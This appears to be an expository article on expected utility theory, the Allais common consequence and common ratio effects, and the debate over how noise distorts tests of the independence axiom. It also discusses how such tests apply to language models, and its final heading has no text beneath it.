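# Human violations of expected utility theory as a yardstick for machine decision-making

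## Expected utility theory and the standards for judging a choice

In economics and much of philosophy, expected utility theory is the standard account of how a consistent agent chooses between options with uncertain outcomes. Economists use it to explain, predict and recommend such choices, as Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk*. Since the early 1950s, experimenters have recorded regular departures from the theory in people's choices. Researchers now give the same choice problems to language models, the programs behind AI chatbots. Whether a given answer counts as a departure depends on exactly what the theory requires, which is less than many readers expect.

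### Lotteries, expected value and expected utility

A lottery is a list of possible outcomes with the probability of each. Its expected value is the average payoff, each payoff weighted by its probability. Four lotteries serve as the running example here, with payoffs in money:

- A: 3,000 for certain
- B: an 80% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing
- C: a 25% chance of 3,000, otherwise nothing
- D: a 20% chance of 4,000, otherwise nothing

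An agent chooses between A and B and then, separately, between C and D. A and C are the riskier lotteries, and each has the higher expected value in its pair (3,200 for A and 3,000 for B; 800 for C and 750 for D).

Early writers on probability thought it reasonable to pay anything up to the expected value of a gamble. *Developments in Non-Expected Utility Theory* (Starmer, 2000) traces the break with this view to Daniel Bernoulli, who in 1738 discussed what is now called the St Petersburg game. Someone flips a coin until it lands heads and pays the player 2ⁿ dollars if the first head comes on flip n. The probability of this is 1/2ⁿ, so each possible value of n adds one dollar to the expected value. Since n has no upper limit, the expected value is infinite. Bernoulli believed most people would still pay only a small sum to play.

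His solution was to average something other than money. Each outcome x has a subjective value, or utility, u(x), and the worth of a lottery L that yields outcomes x₁ to xₙ with probabilities p₁ to pₙ is its expected utility:

EU(L) = p₁u(x₁) + p₂u(x₂) + … + pₙu(xₙ)

Suppose utility is the square root of the payoff, so each extra dollar adds less utility than the one before. The St Petersburg game then has an expected utility of about 2.41, the same as a sure payment of about $5.83. That payment is the game's certainty equivalent, the sure amount the agent finds exactly as good as the lottery.

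The same utility function gives a definite answer for the four lotteries:

| Lottery | Expected value | Expected utility with u(x) = √x |
|---|---|---|
| A | 3,000 | 54.8 |
| B | 3,200 | 50.6 |
| C | 750 | 13.7 |
| D | 800 | 12.6 |

An agent with square-root utility chooses A and C, while a risk-neutral agent, whose utility is proportional to money, chooses B and D.

### The four axioms

Bernoulli simply assumed a numerical scale of utility, and economists of the early twentieth century distrusted such scales. Interest revived in the 1940s, when the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern derived the scale from conditions on preferences alone. Write L ≽ M when an agent finds lottery L at least as good as lottery M, L ~ M when the agent is indifferent, and {L, p; M, 1−p} for a mixture that yields L with probability p and M otherwise. The Stanford Encyclopedia of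 Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) lists the axioms in this form:

- Completeness: the agent can compare any two lotteries. For all L₁ and L₂, L₁ ≽ L₂ or L₂ ≽ L₁.
- Transitivity: the comparisons do not run in a circle. If L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then L₁ ≽ L₃.
- Continuity: some mixture of a better and a worse lottery is exactly as good as one that lies between them. If L₁ ≽ L₂ and L₂ ≽ L₃, then there is a probability p such that L₂ ~ {L₁, p; L₃, 1−p}.
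- Independence: mixing two lotteries with the same third lottery, in the same proportion, does not reverse the preference between them. For every L₃ and every p above 0 and up to 1, L₁ ≽ L₂ if and only if {L₁, p; L₃, 1−p} ≽ {L₂, p; L₃, 1−p}.

Continuity rules out outcomes of infinite value or infinite badness. An agent violates it if they would refuse a dollar that came with any risk of death, however tiny.

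The independence axiom carries most of the theory's empirical content, as Starmer observes, and it is the one that most rival theories relax. The thought behind it concerns what a choice can affect. If a coin lands tails, the agent gets L₃ whichever option they picked, so the choice matters only if the coin lands heads, and then it is just the choice between L₁ and L₂. The four lotteries have this structure. C is a 25% chance of playing A, and D is a 25% chance of playing B, since 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. In both cases the remaining 75% yields nothing. An agent who prefers A to B must therefore prefer C to D. (This treats a two-stage lottery as equivalent to the one-stage lottery with the same final probabilities, which is a further assumption, though few people find it troubling on paper.)

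### What the theorem delivers

Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent satisfies the four axioms if and only if it ranks all lotteries by the expected value of some utility function u. Results of this kind are called representation theorems. The proof builds the utility scale from the agent's preferences, as the running example shows.

We can assign a utility of 1 to the best outcome, 4,000, and 0 to the worst, nothing. By continuity, there is some probability p at which the agent finds 3,000 for certain exactly as good as a p chance of 4,000 and otherwise nothing. We define the utility of 3,000 as p. By independence, replacing 3,000 in any lottery with a p chance of 4,000 leaves the lottery exactly as good as it was. Each lottery then reduces to a single chance of winning 4,000, which is its expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery with the larger chance.

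For the agent with square-root utility, p is √3,000/√4,000, or about 0.87, so A is as good as an 87% chance of 4,000 and better than B, which offers an 80% chance. For the risk-neutral agent, p is 0.75, so B is better. C is as good as a p/4 chance of 4,000, and D offers a 0.8/4 chance, so both choices depend on whether p is above or below 0.8. The theory allows an agent any value of p, but it rules out acting as if p were above 0.8 in one pair and below it in the other.

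The utility function is unique up to positive affine transformation, which means its zero point and unit are arbitrary, like those of a temperature scale. Replacing u with a·u + b, where a is positive, leaves the agent's preferences unchanged, just as Celsius becomes Fahrenheit after multiplying by 9/5 and adding 32. Other transformations can change those preferences. Squaring the square-root utilities, for example, preserves the ranking of sums of money, but it turns √x into x, and the agent switches from A to B.

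Philosophers disagree about what a utility function is. Psychological realists, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls them, hold that utility measures something in the agent, such as strength of desire. Formalists, including many contemporary economists, treat it as a convenient summary of preferences. The formalist reading makes the theory easy to apply to a machine, because one can ask whether the machine's choices fit some utility function without first deciding whether it desires anything.

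### Why risk aversion is not a violation

An agent is risk averse if it prefers a sure amount to any risky lottery with the same expected value. In expected utility theory, this follows from a concave utility function, one that flattens as payoffs grow. The square-root agent's certainty equivalent for B is 2,560, since √2,560 equals 0.8 × √4,000. The agent would therefore give up 640 in expected value to avoid the risk, without violating any axiom.

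Starmer points out that expected utility theory uses one curve to represent both how much a person cares about additional money and how much they like or dislike taking chances. He sees this simplicity as both a strength and a restriction of the theory. Several rival theories represent attitudes to money and to risk separately.

An agent's choices also depend on what its utility is a function of. Most theorists define an outcome to include everything about the agent's situation that matters to them, so a monetary outcome is, strictly, the agent's total wealth. The calculations above apply the square root to winnings alone. If the same agent already owns 50,000 and takes the square root of total wealth, the curve is nearly straight over the range of possible winnings, and the agent picks B and D. Both versions are consistent, so an experimenter can learn nothing about consistency from a refusal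 of B alone, and little about the agent's utility function without knowing what else the agent takes into account.

### Three standards that can disagree

Discussions of rational choice in people and machines often run together three standards. An agent can be consistent with the axioms. An agent can maximise expected value, which means always taking the lottery with the highest average payoff. Or an agent can resemble people, choosing as people choose in the same problems. Here the human majority goes for A in one pair and D in the other, a finding that the next section takes up. The four possible pairs of choices come out as follows, leaving aside exact indifference:

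| Choices | Consistent with the axioms | Maximises expected value | Matches the human majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| A and C | Yes | No | No |
| B and D | Yes | Yes | No |
| A and D | No | No | Yes |
| B and C | No | No | No |

An agent that maximises expected value is consistent, because the theory permits a linear utility function. But a consistent agent need not maximise expected value, as A and C show. In this problem, no agent can both choose as most people do and satisfy the axioms, so a developer cannot get both from a model.

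The standards also require different evidence. One choice can show that an agent fails to maximise expected value, because taking A over B gives up 200 on average. A single choice between A and B cannot show inconsistency, because each answer fits some utility function. Judging resemblance to people requires data on human choices, as well as a decision about which people to compare the agent with and whether it should match their majority answer or the full spread of their answers.

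In *Sparks of Rationality* (2026), Tak, Banayeeanzade and colleagues apply all three standards to language models. They test the models on the four axioms, measure how closely choices follow differences in expected value, and compare the results with findings from human studies. They describe the models that work through a problem before answering as "maximizing expected gains as prescribed by EUT" (expected utility theory). But the theory prescribes maximizing expected gains only for an agent whose utility is linear in money. A model that chose A and C would not fit that description, but it would still satisfy every axiom they test.

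### Norms and descriptions

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Descriptive Decision Theory* (2017) distinguishes descriptive theories of choice, which characterise what people are disposed to choose, from normative theories, which characterise what they ought to be disposed to choose. Expected utility theory has served as both. On the modest descriptive version, people choose *as if* they assigned utilities to outcomes and maximised expected utility. On a bolder version, they also really have degrees of desire and belief that produce their choices.

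If people choose A and D, expected utility theory is wrong as a description of their behaviour. It can still stand as a normative theory, and their choices are then irrational, provided that the axioms do bind a rational agent, which is disputed. Starmer, whose interest is descriptive, does not discount evidence about behaviour merely because it violates an axiom.

Even as a norm, the theory requires little. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* calls normative decision theory a minimal account of rationality, one that leaves aside which desires are appropriate and which beliefs are reasonable. An agent who wants as little money as possible, with u(x) = −x, picks A over B because A's expected payout is 3,000 rather than 3,200, and picks C over D for the same reason. The cautious square-root agent makes the same choices. An observer who sees an agent pass the consistency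 test therefore learns almost nothing about whether its goals are sensible or match its user's.

### How experimenters test the axioms

Utility functions can't be observed directly, and expected utility theory permits almost any of them, so almost any single choice is consistent with the theory. Experimenters therefore test the axioms, most of which an agent must satisfy for the theory to hold. In a paired choice test, they use two problems, such as A against B and C against D, for which the theory requires that an agent prefer A to B if and only if it prefers C to D.

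People do not always give the same answer to the same question, even when the repetitions come close together, so one reversal does not establish a violation of independence. Echenique and Tserenjigmid, in *Robust Testing of the Allais Paradox by Paired Choices vs. Paired Valuations* (2026), separate two sources of variation: different people have different preferences, and one person may choose differently on different occasions. If every individual is consistent and people differ only in utility, the share choosing A must equal the share choosing C. Now suppose that a single agent with square-root utility makes random errors of a fixed typical size when judging each lottery's utility. The utility gap between A and B is about 4.2, while the gap between C and D is only a quarter of that, so errors overturn the second preference more often. Under a standard (logistic) model of error, an agent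 who chooses A 80% of the time would choose C only about 59% of the time. An experimenter who compared these percentages would report a violation of independence, even though the agent's underlying utilities obey it.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid call the requirement of equal shares the weak paired choice test. They recommend a strong test, which counts a violation only when the majority choice flips. In the example, both shares exceed one half, so the strong test correctly finds no violation. They prove that it avoids false alarms under a wide range of assumptions about noise. However, it also misses real reversals when there are too few to change the majority choice.

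A valuation test compares stated amounts instead of choices. The experimenter asks what sure sum is exactly as good as B, and then what prize, if won with a 25% chance, is exactly as good as D. Under expected utility theory the two amounts are equal, and for the square-root agent both are 2,560. In 1964, Gordon Becker, Morris DeGroot and Jacob Marschak published a procedure for eliciting honest amounts. The participant names the lowest price at which they would sell the lottery, and the experimenter draws a price at random. If it is at least as high as the named price, the participant receives the drawn price; otherwise, they play the lottery. Naming a false price can only cause a sale the participant does not want or prevent one they do. Experimenters also use lists or sequences of choices between the lottery and a changing sure sum, and infer the certainty equivalent from the point where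 the participant switches.

In *Distinguishing Common Ratio Preferences from Common Ratio Effects Using Paired Valuation Tasks* (2024), McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues proposed paired valuations because noise makes paired choices hard to interpret. Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that noise can distort average valuations too. If the square-root agent misjudges each comparison by 3 units of utility, up or down with equal chance, its stated amounts average about 2,569 in the first problem and 2,704 in the second, although its true valuation is 2,560 in both. The averages are too high because converting utility back into money means squaring, which stretches upward errors more than downward ones. The distortion is larger in the scaled-down problem because the same error counts four times as much there. Every method of testing the axioms requires some assumption about how errors arise.

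Experimenters must also decide whether to pay participants real money. Many of the classic problems used imaginary money, on the assumption that people know how they would act if the choice were real. *Risk Alignment in Agentic AI Systems* (2024) summarises a 2002 experiment by Charles Holt and Susan Laury that casts doubt on this assumption. Participants were more risk averse when they would actually receive the payoffs, and raising the stakes made them more cautious only when the money was real. The wider evidence is mixed. Fitzgerald's *Identifying the impact of hypothetical stakes on experimental outcomes and treatment effects* (2026) cites a review of 36 studies, in 26 of which hypothetical stakes shifted the typical response on at least one measure. It also cites recent studies that found no significant difference in some average outcomes.

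Fitzgerald argues that such averages are the wrong measure for most experiments. When an experiment changes something, researchers need to know whether the *effect* of the change differs between real and hypothetical stakes, and equal averages cannot establish that. A test of independence is this type of experiment, since it compares choices before and after the probabilities shrink. Real money might move a participant from B to A and from D to C, which would change their measured risk aversion considerably but not their consistency. Real money could also change only one of the two choices. Only an experiment that varies both the problem and the stakes can distinguish these cases.

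### Putting the same questions to a language model

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to each possible next token, a word or piece of a word, given the text so far. In pretraining, developers adjust its many numerical parameters so that it predicts a very large body of text, most of it written by people. Fine-tuning then trains it further on instructions, human ratings or problems with checkable answers. Developers increasingly rely on this later stage for improvements, heise online reported in *AI Safety Report 2026*. Some of the resulting models, called reasoning models, work through a problem at length before answering, while conversational models mainly answer directly. An experimenter writes the lotteries into a prompt, and the software draws one token after another at random according to the model's probabilities. Repeated answers to one prompt therefore vary,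 by an amount that depends on a setting called temperature. If a model gives the answer "A" a probability of 80% and "B" 20% at temperature 1, the share of A becomes about 94% at temperature 0.5 and 67% at temperature 2. At temperature 0 the software should always choose the most likely token, but the AI company Thinking Machines found in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* that commercial services still do not return identical answers every time. A hundred answers from one model are thus more like a hundred choices by one inconsistent person than a survey of a hundred people, and the percentages depend partly on the temperature the experimenter sets. For one-token answers, temperature changes the size of the majority but not which answer has it, so it makes sense to check whether a model's majority choice flips between the two problems before interpreting a difference in shares.

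## The common consequence and common ratio effects

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published two thought experiments that challenge expected utility theory as a description of how people choose. In each, a person chooses twice between a safer and a riskier lottery, and may well take the safer one the first time and the riskier one the second, which the independence axiom forbids. Economists call the pattern in his first problem the common consequence effect, or the Allais paradox, and the pattern in his second the common ratio effect. Lotteries A to D from the previous section are a later version of the second problem. In every problem below, the first choice is between A and B and the second is between C and D, and A and C are the safer options.

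### The original problems

Allais's first problem is easiest to follow as a draw from 100 numbered tickets, with prizes in millions of francs:

| Lottery | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| B | 0 | 500 | 100 |
| C | 100 | 100 | 0 |
| D | 0 | 500 | 0 |

In the first choice, option A pays 100 million for certain, while B offers a 10% chance of 500 million, an 89% chance of 100 million and a 1% chance of nothing. In the second choice, C offers an 11% chance of 100 million and D a 10% chance of 500 million. A person who picks A refuses to risk a certain 100 million. If the same person then picks D, they accept a chance of winning that is one percentage point lower in exchange for a prize five times as large. Allais remarked that the additional one chance in 100 of winning nothing matters little in the second choice.

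His second problem offers 100 million for certain (A) or a 98% chance of 500 million (B). Dividing both chances of winning by 100 gives a 1% chance of 100 million (C) and a 0.98% chance of 500 million (D).

*Prospect Theory* (Kahneman and Tversky, 1979) made both problems famous, using smaller sums. Its common ratio problem, with prizes of 3,000 and 4,000, is the running example. In the first choice, 80% of participants took A, and in the second, 65% took D. At least 45% must therefore have taken both A and D, but the exact share is unknown because the raw data are lost.

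Kahneman and Tversky's common consequence problem offered a choice between 2,400 Israeli pounds for certain (A) and a gamble with a 33% chance of 2,500, a 66% chance of 2,400 and a 1% chance of nothing (B). Both options include a 66% chance of 2,400. Replacing that chance with nothing leaves a choice between a 34% chance of 2,400 (C) and a 33% chance of 2,500 (D). A later reconstruction from the published percentages puts the share of participants who chose both A and D at about 59%. It also gives a count of minus three people for B and C, so at least one published figure must contain a rounding or reporting error.

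Kahneman and Tversky attributed such choices to a certainty effect, in which people give too much weight to outcomes that are certain compared with outcomes that are probable. Their theory builds this into a rule for weighting probabilities, which a later section explains.

### Why choosing A and D contradicts independence

In the ticket table, A and B differ only on tickets 1 to 11. C and D differ only on those same tickets, and in the same way. Let G be the lottery that those eleven tickets form under B and D, a 10/11 chance of 500 million and otherwise nothing. In the notation of the previous section, the four lotteries are:

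- A = {100 million, 0.11; 100 million, 0.89}
- B = {G, 0.11; 100 million, 0.89}
- C = {100 million, 0.11; nothing, 0.89}
- D = {G, 0.11; nothing, 0.89}

Independence allows us to ignore whatever the two options in a pair share. An agent must therefore prefer A to B if and only if it prefers 100 million to G, and the same condition applies to preferring C to D. An agent that prefers A to B and D to C would have to prefer 100 million to G and also G to 100 million.

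The same contradiction appears in utilities. We can set the utility of nothing to zero, since the zero point is arbitrary. Preferring A to B then means

u(100) > 0.10·u(500) + 0.89·u(100), which simplifies to 0.11·u(100) > 0.10·u(500).

Preferring D to C means 0.10·u(500) > 0.11·u(100). No utility function satisfies both, however cautious or greedy the agent.

The common ratio problem leads to the same kind of contradiction, as the previous section showed. Choosing A requires u(3,000) to be more than 0.8·u(4,000), and choosing D requires it to be less. An agent who chooses B and C violates the axiom just as badly, a pattern researchers call the reverse effect.

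### The probability triangle

Economists often draw these problems in a triangle, using three fixed outcomes such as 0, 3,000 and 4,000. The horizontal axis gives the probability of the worst outcome, and the vertical axis gives the probability of the best. The remaining probability goes to the middle outcome, so the bottom-left corner is 3,000 for certain. Moving right makes a lottery worse, and moving up makes it better.

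In the running example, A is at the bottom-left corner of the triangle, (0, 0), and B is on the sloping side at (0.2, 0.8). C is on the bottom edge at (0.75, 0), and D is at (0.8, 0.2). The lines from A to B and from C to D are parallel, with a slope of 4, but the second is a quarter as long. In Allais's first problem, the two lines are also parallel, with a slope of 10, and have the same length.

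An indifference curve joins lotteries that an agent finds equally good. For an expected utility agent, these curves are parallel straight lines with the slope

[u(middle) − u(worst)] / [u(best) − u(middle)].

The slope measures how much the chance of the best outcome must rise to compensate the agent for each extra percentage point of risk of the worst. For the agent with square-root utility, the slope is about 6.5, which is steeper than 4, so the agent prefers A and C. For the risk-neutral agent it is 3, so that agent prefers B and D. Since the slope is the same everywhere in the triangle, an agent prefers A to B exactly when it prefers C to D.

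Someone who prefers A and D has curves steeper than 4 near the bottom-left corner and flatter than 4 near the bottom right. Economists say such curves fan out. The reverse pattern, B and C, requires curves that fan in. Many theories meant to improve on expected utility are, in effect, proposals about how the curves bend or fan.

### How often the effects appear

Pavlo Blavatskyy, Andreas Ortmann and Valentyn Panchenko collected the data from decades of such experiments. The first of their two meta-studies, Blavatskyy, Ortmann and Panchenko (2022), in *On the Experimental Robustness of the Allais Paradox*, covers the common consequence effect and calls it "a fragile empirical finding". The second, Blavatskyy, Panchenko and Ortmann (2022), in *How common is the common-ratio effect?*, reports the results of both:

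| | Common consequence | Common ratio |
|---|---|---|
| Articles | 29 | 39 |
| Experimental designs | 81 | 143 |
| Observations | 8,947 | 14,909 |
| Standard effect (A and D) | 38 designs (46.9%) | 85 designs (59.4%) |
| No effect | 27 designs (33.3%) | 43 designs (30.1%) |
| Reverse effect (B and C) | 16 designs (19.8%) | 15 designs (10.5%) |

They reanalysed participants' choices instead of pooling published statistics. Many of the articles had other aims, such as comparing groups with individuals or studying smokers, so their authors had little reason to suppress a failure to find the effect. This should limit publication bias.

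A design counts as showing the standard effect if significantly more participants choose A and D than choose B and C. The total number of people who violate the theory matters only indirectly. In a small-stakes laboratory experiment by Steffen Huck and Wieland Müller, only 4 of 79 students violated the theory when the money was imaginary and 6 of 74 when it was real. In both versions, more students chose A and D than chose B and C. Blavatskyy and colleagues object that readers might cite such a study as support for the paradox even though the theory correctly described nine participants in ten.

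The percentages also depend on which problems researchers chose. *Connecting Common Ratio and Common Consequence Preferences* (McGranaghan, Nielsen and colleagues, 2026) reanalyzed the data from both meta-studies and found that 48 of the 143 common ratio designs used Kahneman and Tversky's probabilities, and 34 of the 81 common consequence designs used Allais's. It subtracted the share of participants choosing B and C from the share choosing A and D. For the common ratio effect, the difference averaged 30 percentage points at the classic probabilities and 19 at other probabilities. For the common consequence effect, it averaged 17 points at the classic probabilities and minus 3 at other probabilities.

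### What makes them appear, vanish or reverse

The strongest influence on the common ratio effect is the ratio itself. According to Blavatskyy and colleagues, lowering it by 0.1 raises the probability that a participant chooses A and D by about 5 percentage points. Lowering it from the typical 0.25 to Allais's 0.01 would add about 13 points.

The common consequence effect depends heavily on how the riskier lottery splits the probability taken from the middle outcome between the best and worst outcomes. Allais moved 11 percentage points away from 100 million, giving 10 to the best outcome and 1 to the worst. The chances of winning in the second choice are then 11% and 10%, which are easy to treat as the same. With an even split, B might offer a 25% chance of the best outcome, a 50% chance of the middle one and a 25% chance of nothing. The second choice is then between a 50% chance of the middle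 outcome and a 25% chance of the best. Those chances are harder to treat as the same, and in designs of this type the effect tends to reverse. In a 2013 experiment by Blavatskyy with these probabilities, 44% of participants chose B and C, and only 4% chose A and D.

Both effects are more likely when the middle prize is close to the highest, as with 2,400 and 2,500, and when the experimenter states each lottery as a simple list of outcomes and probabilities. In the common ratio data, switching to this format from a lottery in stages, or from frequencies such as "20 out of 100", raises the probability of choosing A and D by about 21 percentage points. In John Conlisk's 1989 experiments, when he presented Allais's first problem in the usual way, with millions of imaginary dollars at stake, 44% of participants chose A and D and 7% chose B and C. When he split the same lotteries into three steps,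 11% chose A and D and 17% chose B and C. Breaking a lottery into stages makes the shared part easier to see, and participants then seem more inclined to ignore it, as independence requires.

Both effects are also more likely when payoffs are large and imaginary. The evidence on large real payoffs is less clear. In the common ratio data, raising real payoffs made choices consistent with expected utility theory more common, but in an earlier version of the common consequence analysis, which covered 83 experiments, higher real payoffs were associated with more A and D choices. Few experimenters can afford large real payoffs, so neither result is much evidence about choices over fortunes like those in Allais's problems.

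Human answers shift so much with the numbers and the wording that the famous percentages are a poor benchmark for testing whether a machine chooses as people do. An experimenter needs human data from the same problem in the same format.

### How noise can imitate the common ratio effect

Random errors, as the previous section showed, can make the shares choosing A and C differ without any change of preference. The logistic model of error gives an idea of how far this could distort the meta-studies. In this model, an agent chooses A over B with probability

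P(A) = 1 / (1 + e^(−g)),

where g is the utility of A minus the utility of B, measured against the size of a typical error. If g is 1.5, the agent picks A 82% of the time. Scaling both chances of winning by 0.25 shrinks the gap to 0.375, so the agent picks C only 59% of the time.

If the errors in the two choices are independent, such an agent chooses A and D 33% of the time (0.82 × 0.41) and B and C 11% of the time (0.18 × 0.59). An experiment with 100 such participants would therefore usually count in the meta-study as a standard common ratio effect. By the same arithmetic, an agent that prefers B by 1.5 would produce the reverse effect.

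However, this kind of noise can't make the agent choose C less than half the time, because a quarter of a positive gap is still positive. The strong paired choice test therefore requires a flipped majority. Among Kahneman and Tversky's participants, 80% chose A but only 35% chose C, and no single agent with a fixed preference and this kind of error could produce that result.

A crowd of such agents could reverse its majority choice even though each agent has consistent underlying utilities. Suppose 65% of a population mildly prefer A, by 1.5, and the other 35% strongly prefer B, by 6. In the first choice, about 53% pick A. In the second, the mild majority makes many more errors while the strong minority remains fairly reliable, so only 45% pick C. McGranaghan and colleagues warn about this aggregation problem. It can distort the results of experiments that pool single choices from many people,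 but not those that sample one agent repeatedly, such as a single language model.

The objection about noise applies less to the common consequence effect. In Allais's first problem, the utility gap between A and B is 0.11·u(100) − 0.10·u(500), and the gap between C and D is the same, so errors of a constant size disturb both choices equally. Noise can still bias the comparison if it is larger in one choice than in the other. McGranaghan and colleagues found that it was larger in the choice between A and B, perhaps because B has three possible outcomes to keep in mind.

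Researchers also disagree about whether an agent with this kind of noise follows expected utility theory. The model above adds a fresh error to each lottery as a whole, and Echenique and Tserenjigmid point out that the resulting momentary preferences almost never obey independence. In their example, an agent values $10 at 8 and $30 at 12, with errors spread evenly between −1 and 1 for each lottery. This agent never chooses a sure $10 over a 90% chance of $30, but when both probabilities are divided by four, it chooses the $10 lottery about 21% of the time. Echenique and Tserenjigmid prefer a model in which the agent's utility for each sum of money varies from moment to moment, but the agent always applies expected utility to its current values. Under that model, the shares choosing A and C must be equal, and even the weak test is fair.

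### Valuations against choices

Paired valuation tasks were meant to avoid the distortion that noise can cause in paired choices. McGranaghan and colleagues (2024) asked 900 online participants to state the amounts that made them indifferent, and found no evidence of a systematic common ratio preference. They also gave the same participants paired choices and showed how noise could produce the common ratio effect without such a preference. Valuations varied a good deal between participants, and those whose valuations showed a common ratio preference were also more likely to show the effect in their choices.

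Researchers can analyse such data in two ways. A mean test compares the average amounts in the two tasks. A sign test checks whether more than half of participants state a higher amount in the second task than in the first. The sign test avoids the distortion of averages described in the previous section because it does not depend on the size of each difference.

Echenique and Tserenjigmid argue that neither test is reliable. They prove that an expected utility agent whose utility is a power of money can produce any pair of positive average valuations, given a suitable degree of risk aversion and suitable symmetric noise. Under the same assumptions, the share of participants who state a higher amount in the first task can range from almost none to almost all, depending on how the errors in the two tasks are correlated. McGranaghan and colleagues had already acknowledged the problem with averages.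 Their defence of the sign test requires the errors to be jointly symmetric, and the dispute is largely about whether real errors meet that condition.

Using the strong paired choice test instead, Echenique and Tserenjigmid find the common ratio effect in 41% of the meta-study's 143 designs and its reverse in 7%. In the choice data from the 2024 experiment, they find the effect and its reverse in 10% of designs each. The first result is hard to explain by errors around a shared preference, since such errors would not favour one direction of flip so heavily. But the result is not conclusive, because a population with mixed preferences can also flip the majority choice.

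McGranaghan and colleagues had proposed a much more lenient criterion. It allows some people to prefer A and C and the rest to prefer B and D, and requires only that each person choose their preferred lottery at least half the time. Suppose two-thirds of participants prefer A and C, and they always choose A but choose C only half the time. The other third always choose B and D. Overall, A is then chosen two-thirds of the time and C one-third of the time. The results of nearly all the designs in the meta-study are consistent with some population of this kind.

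Echenique and Tserenjigmid reply that the lenient criterion also misses most real violations. They simulated an agent that distorts probabilities as prospect theory describes. The agent chose between $12 for certain and a 50% chance of $30, and then between a 20% chance of $12 and a 10% chance of $30. In 10,000 runs of the experiment, with 100 choices per problem, the lenient criterion detected a violation in 3 runs and the strong test in 9,727. Because the lenient criterion almost never detects even a clear violation, its failure to find one is weak evidence that none exists.

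They also offer an explanation for the low rate in the 2024 data. A common ratio reversal can appear only if the sure amount is close enough in value to the risky lottery, because otherwise people would choose the same option both times. They tested another simulated agent that distorts probabilities on 3,645 combinations of prizes and probabilities. It reversed its preference in only 383 of them (10.5%), and in all of these the sure amount was within 20% of the risky lottery's expected value. Earlier experimenters had mostly picked problems in roughly this range. But the agent never showed the reverse effect, so the explanation does not cover why that effect was as common as the standard one among the 2024 participants.

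### Separating preference from noise in individuals

Both sides of this dispute rely on assumptions about how errors behave. In *Common Ratio and Common Consequence Effects Arise from True Preferences*, Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and colleagues tried to avoid most of these assumptions by measuring how long people take to choose. They had 115 students in Zurich choose between the lotteries in 18 pairs. Each student saw every pair 11 times, making 198 choices in total. One pair offered 16 Swiss francs for certain or an 80% chance of 21. Another pair divided both probabilities by four, offering a 25% chance of 16 or a 20% chance of 21. The computer later picked one of each student's choices at random and paid the student accordingly.

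The method relies on the well-established finding that people decide faster when one option is clearly better than when the options are close. For each person and each pair of options, the researchers compared how often the person had chosen each option within one second, within two seconds, and so on for every possible time limit. If the person had chosen A at least as often as B within every limit, they concluded that the person prefers A. This conclusion relies on a theorem that, within a very broad family of models, any combination of utilities and errors that fits such choices and response times must give A the higher utility. The errors must average zero, but they need not be logistic or even symmetric.

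If the condition fails, the method is inconclusive. One participant chose the riskier lottery in a scaled-down pair 6 times out of 11, which a simple majority rule would have counted as a common ratio effect. The researchers did not count it because the response times did not support a preference for either lottery.

Participants gave the same answer all 11 times in only 42% of cases, but the method still identified a preference in about 89%. The table gives the share who preferred the riskier lottery among participants whose preferences were clear in both choices:

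| Problem set | Prefer B to A | Prefer D to C |
|---|---|---|
| Common ratio, set 1 | 9% | 61% |
| Common ratio, set 2 | 12% | 65% |
| Common ratio, set 3 | 14% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set 1 | 37% | 52% |
| Common consequence, set 2 | 33% | 31% |
| Common consequence, set 3 | 34% | 53% |

The common ratio effect is large in all three sets, and the common consequence effect appears in two of the three. These results are the best evidence that noise doesn't explain all the violations, because the method establishes each person's preferences before aggregating across people. However, the sample was small and consisted of students at one university. The sample problems that Alós-Ferrer and colleagues describe also have probabilities close to the classic ones, so the effects could be much weaker at other probabilities.

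### Away from the classic problems

In their 2026 study, McGranaghan and colleagues set out to cover the rest of the range. They recruited 2,102 online participants and used 20 combinations of two numbers: p, the chance of winning in the risky lottery B, and r, the ratio by which both chances of winning shrink. Their design connects the two effects by adding a third lottery, B′. With p = 0.5 and r = 0.2, the lotteries are as follows, where H is a prize larger than $15:

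- A: $15 for certain
- B: a 50% chance of H, otherwise nothing
- B′: an 80% chance of $15, a 10% chance of H, otherwise nothing
- C: a 20% chance of $15, otherwise nothing
- D: a 10% chance of H, otherwise nothing

A choice between A and B, followed by a choice between C and D, is a common ratio problem. Replacing B with B′ makes it a common consequence problem, because A and B′ share an 80% chance of $15, which becomes an 80% chance of nothing in C and D. B′ is equivalent to an 80% chance of playing A and a 20% chance of playing B. Under expected utility theory, such a mixture can never be better than both A and B.

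Participants stated the H that would make them indifferent in each choice. Under expected utility theory, H should be the same in all three. On average, they needed $38 to accept B instead of A, $29 to accept B′ instead of A, and $33 to accept D instead of C. They were more willing to take the risk in the scaled-down choice between C and D than in the choice between A and B, needing $5 less, which is the common ratio effect. They needed $4 more in the scaled-down choice than in the choice between A and B′, which is the reverse common consequence effect. They also needed $9 less to accept the mixture B′ than to accept B, which shows a liking for mixtures. The common ratio effect equals the common consequence effect plus the liking for mixtures (5 = −4 + 9).

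Across the 20 combinations, the common ratio effect grew as r fell and disappeared at the largest values of r, while p made little difference to it. The common consequence effect depended mainly on p. It was slightly positive when p was 0.8 or 0.9 and strongly reversed when p was low. Participants' liking for mixtures grew as either p or r fell. Near the classic problems, where p is high and r is low, participants therefore showed the two standard effects and little interest in mixtures. Over much of the remaining range, they showed a modest common ratio effect, a pronounced reverse common consequence effect and a clear liking for mixtures.

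Noise probably did not produce these averages, because the participants' choices showed the same patterns as their valuations. The researchers had used pilot data to select prizes for the choice tasks so that problems where noise exaggerates an effect would roughly balance problems where it hides one. The common ratio effect was more prevalent than in the 2024 experiment, at least partly because that experiment did not go below r = 0.2 and the effect is strongest at r = 0.1.

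The averages describe few individuals well. Only 15% of the individual response patterns combined a common ratio effect, a reverse common consequence effect and a liking for mixtures, though no other combination was more common. Another 21% showed both standard effects. Because participants answered some questions twice, the researchers could estimate how much of the variation came from noise rather than lasting differences between people. Noise accounted for about half of the variation in the valuations and about 70% of the variation in the differences between valuations, which measure the effects.

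### The upside-potential model

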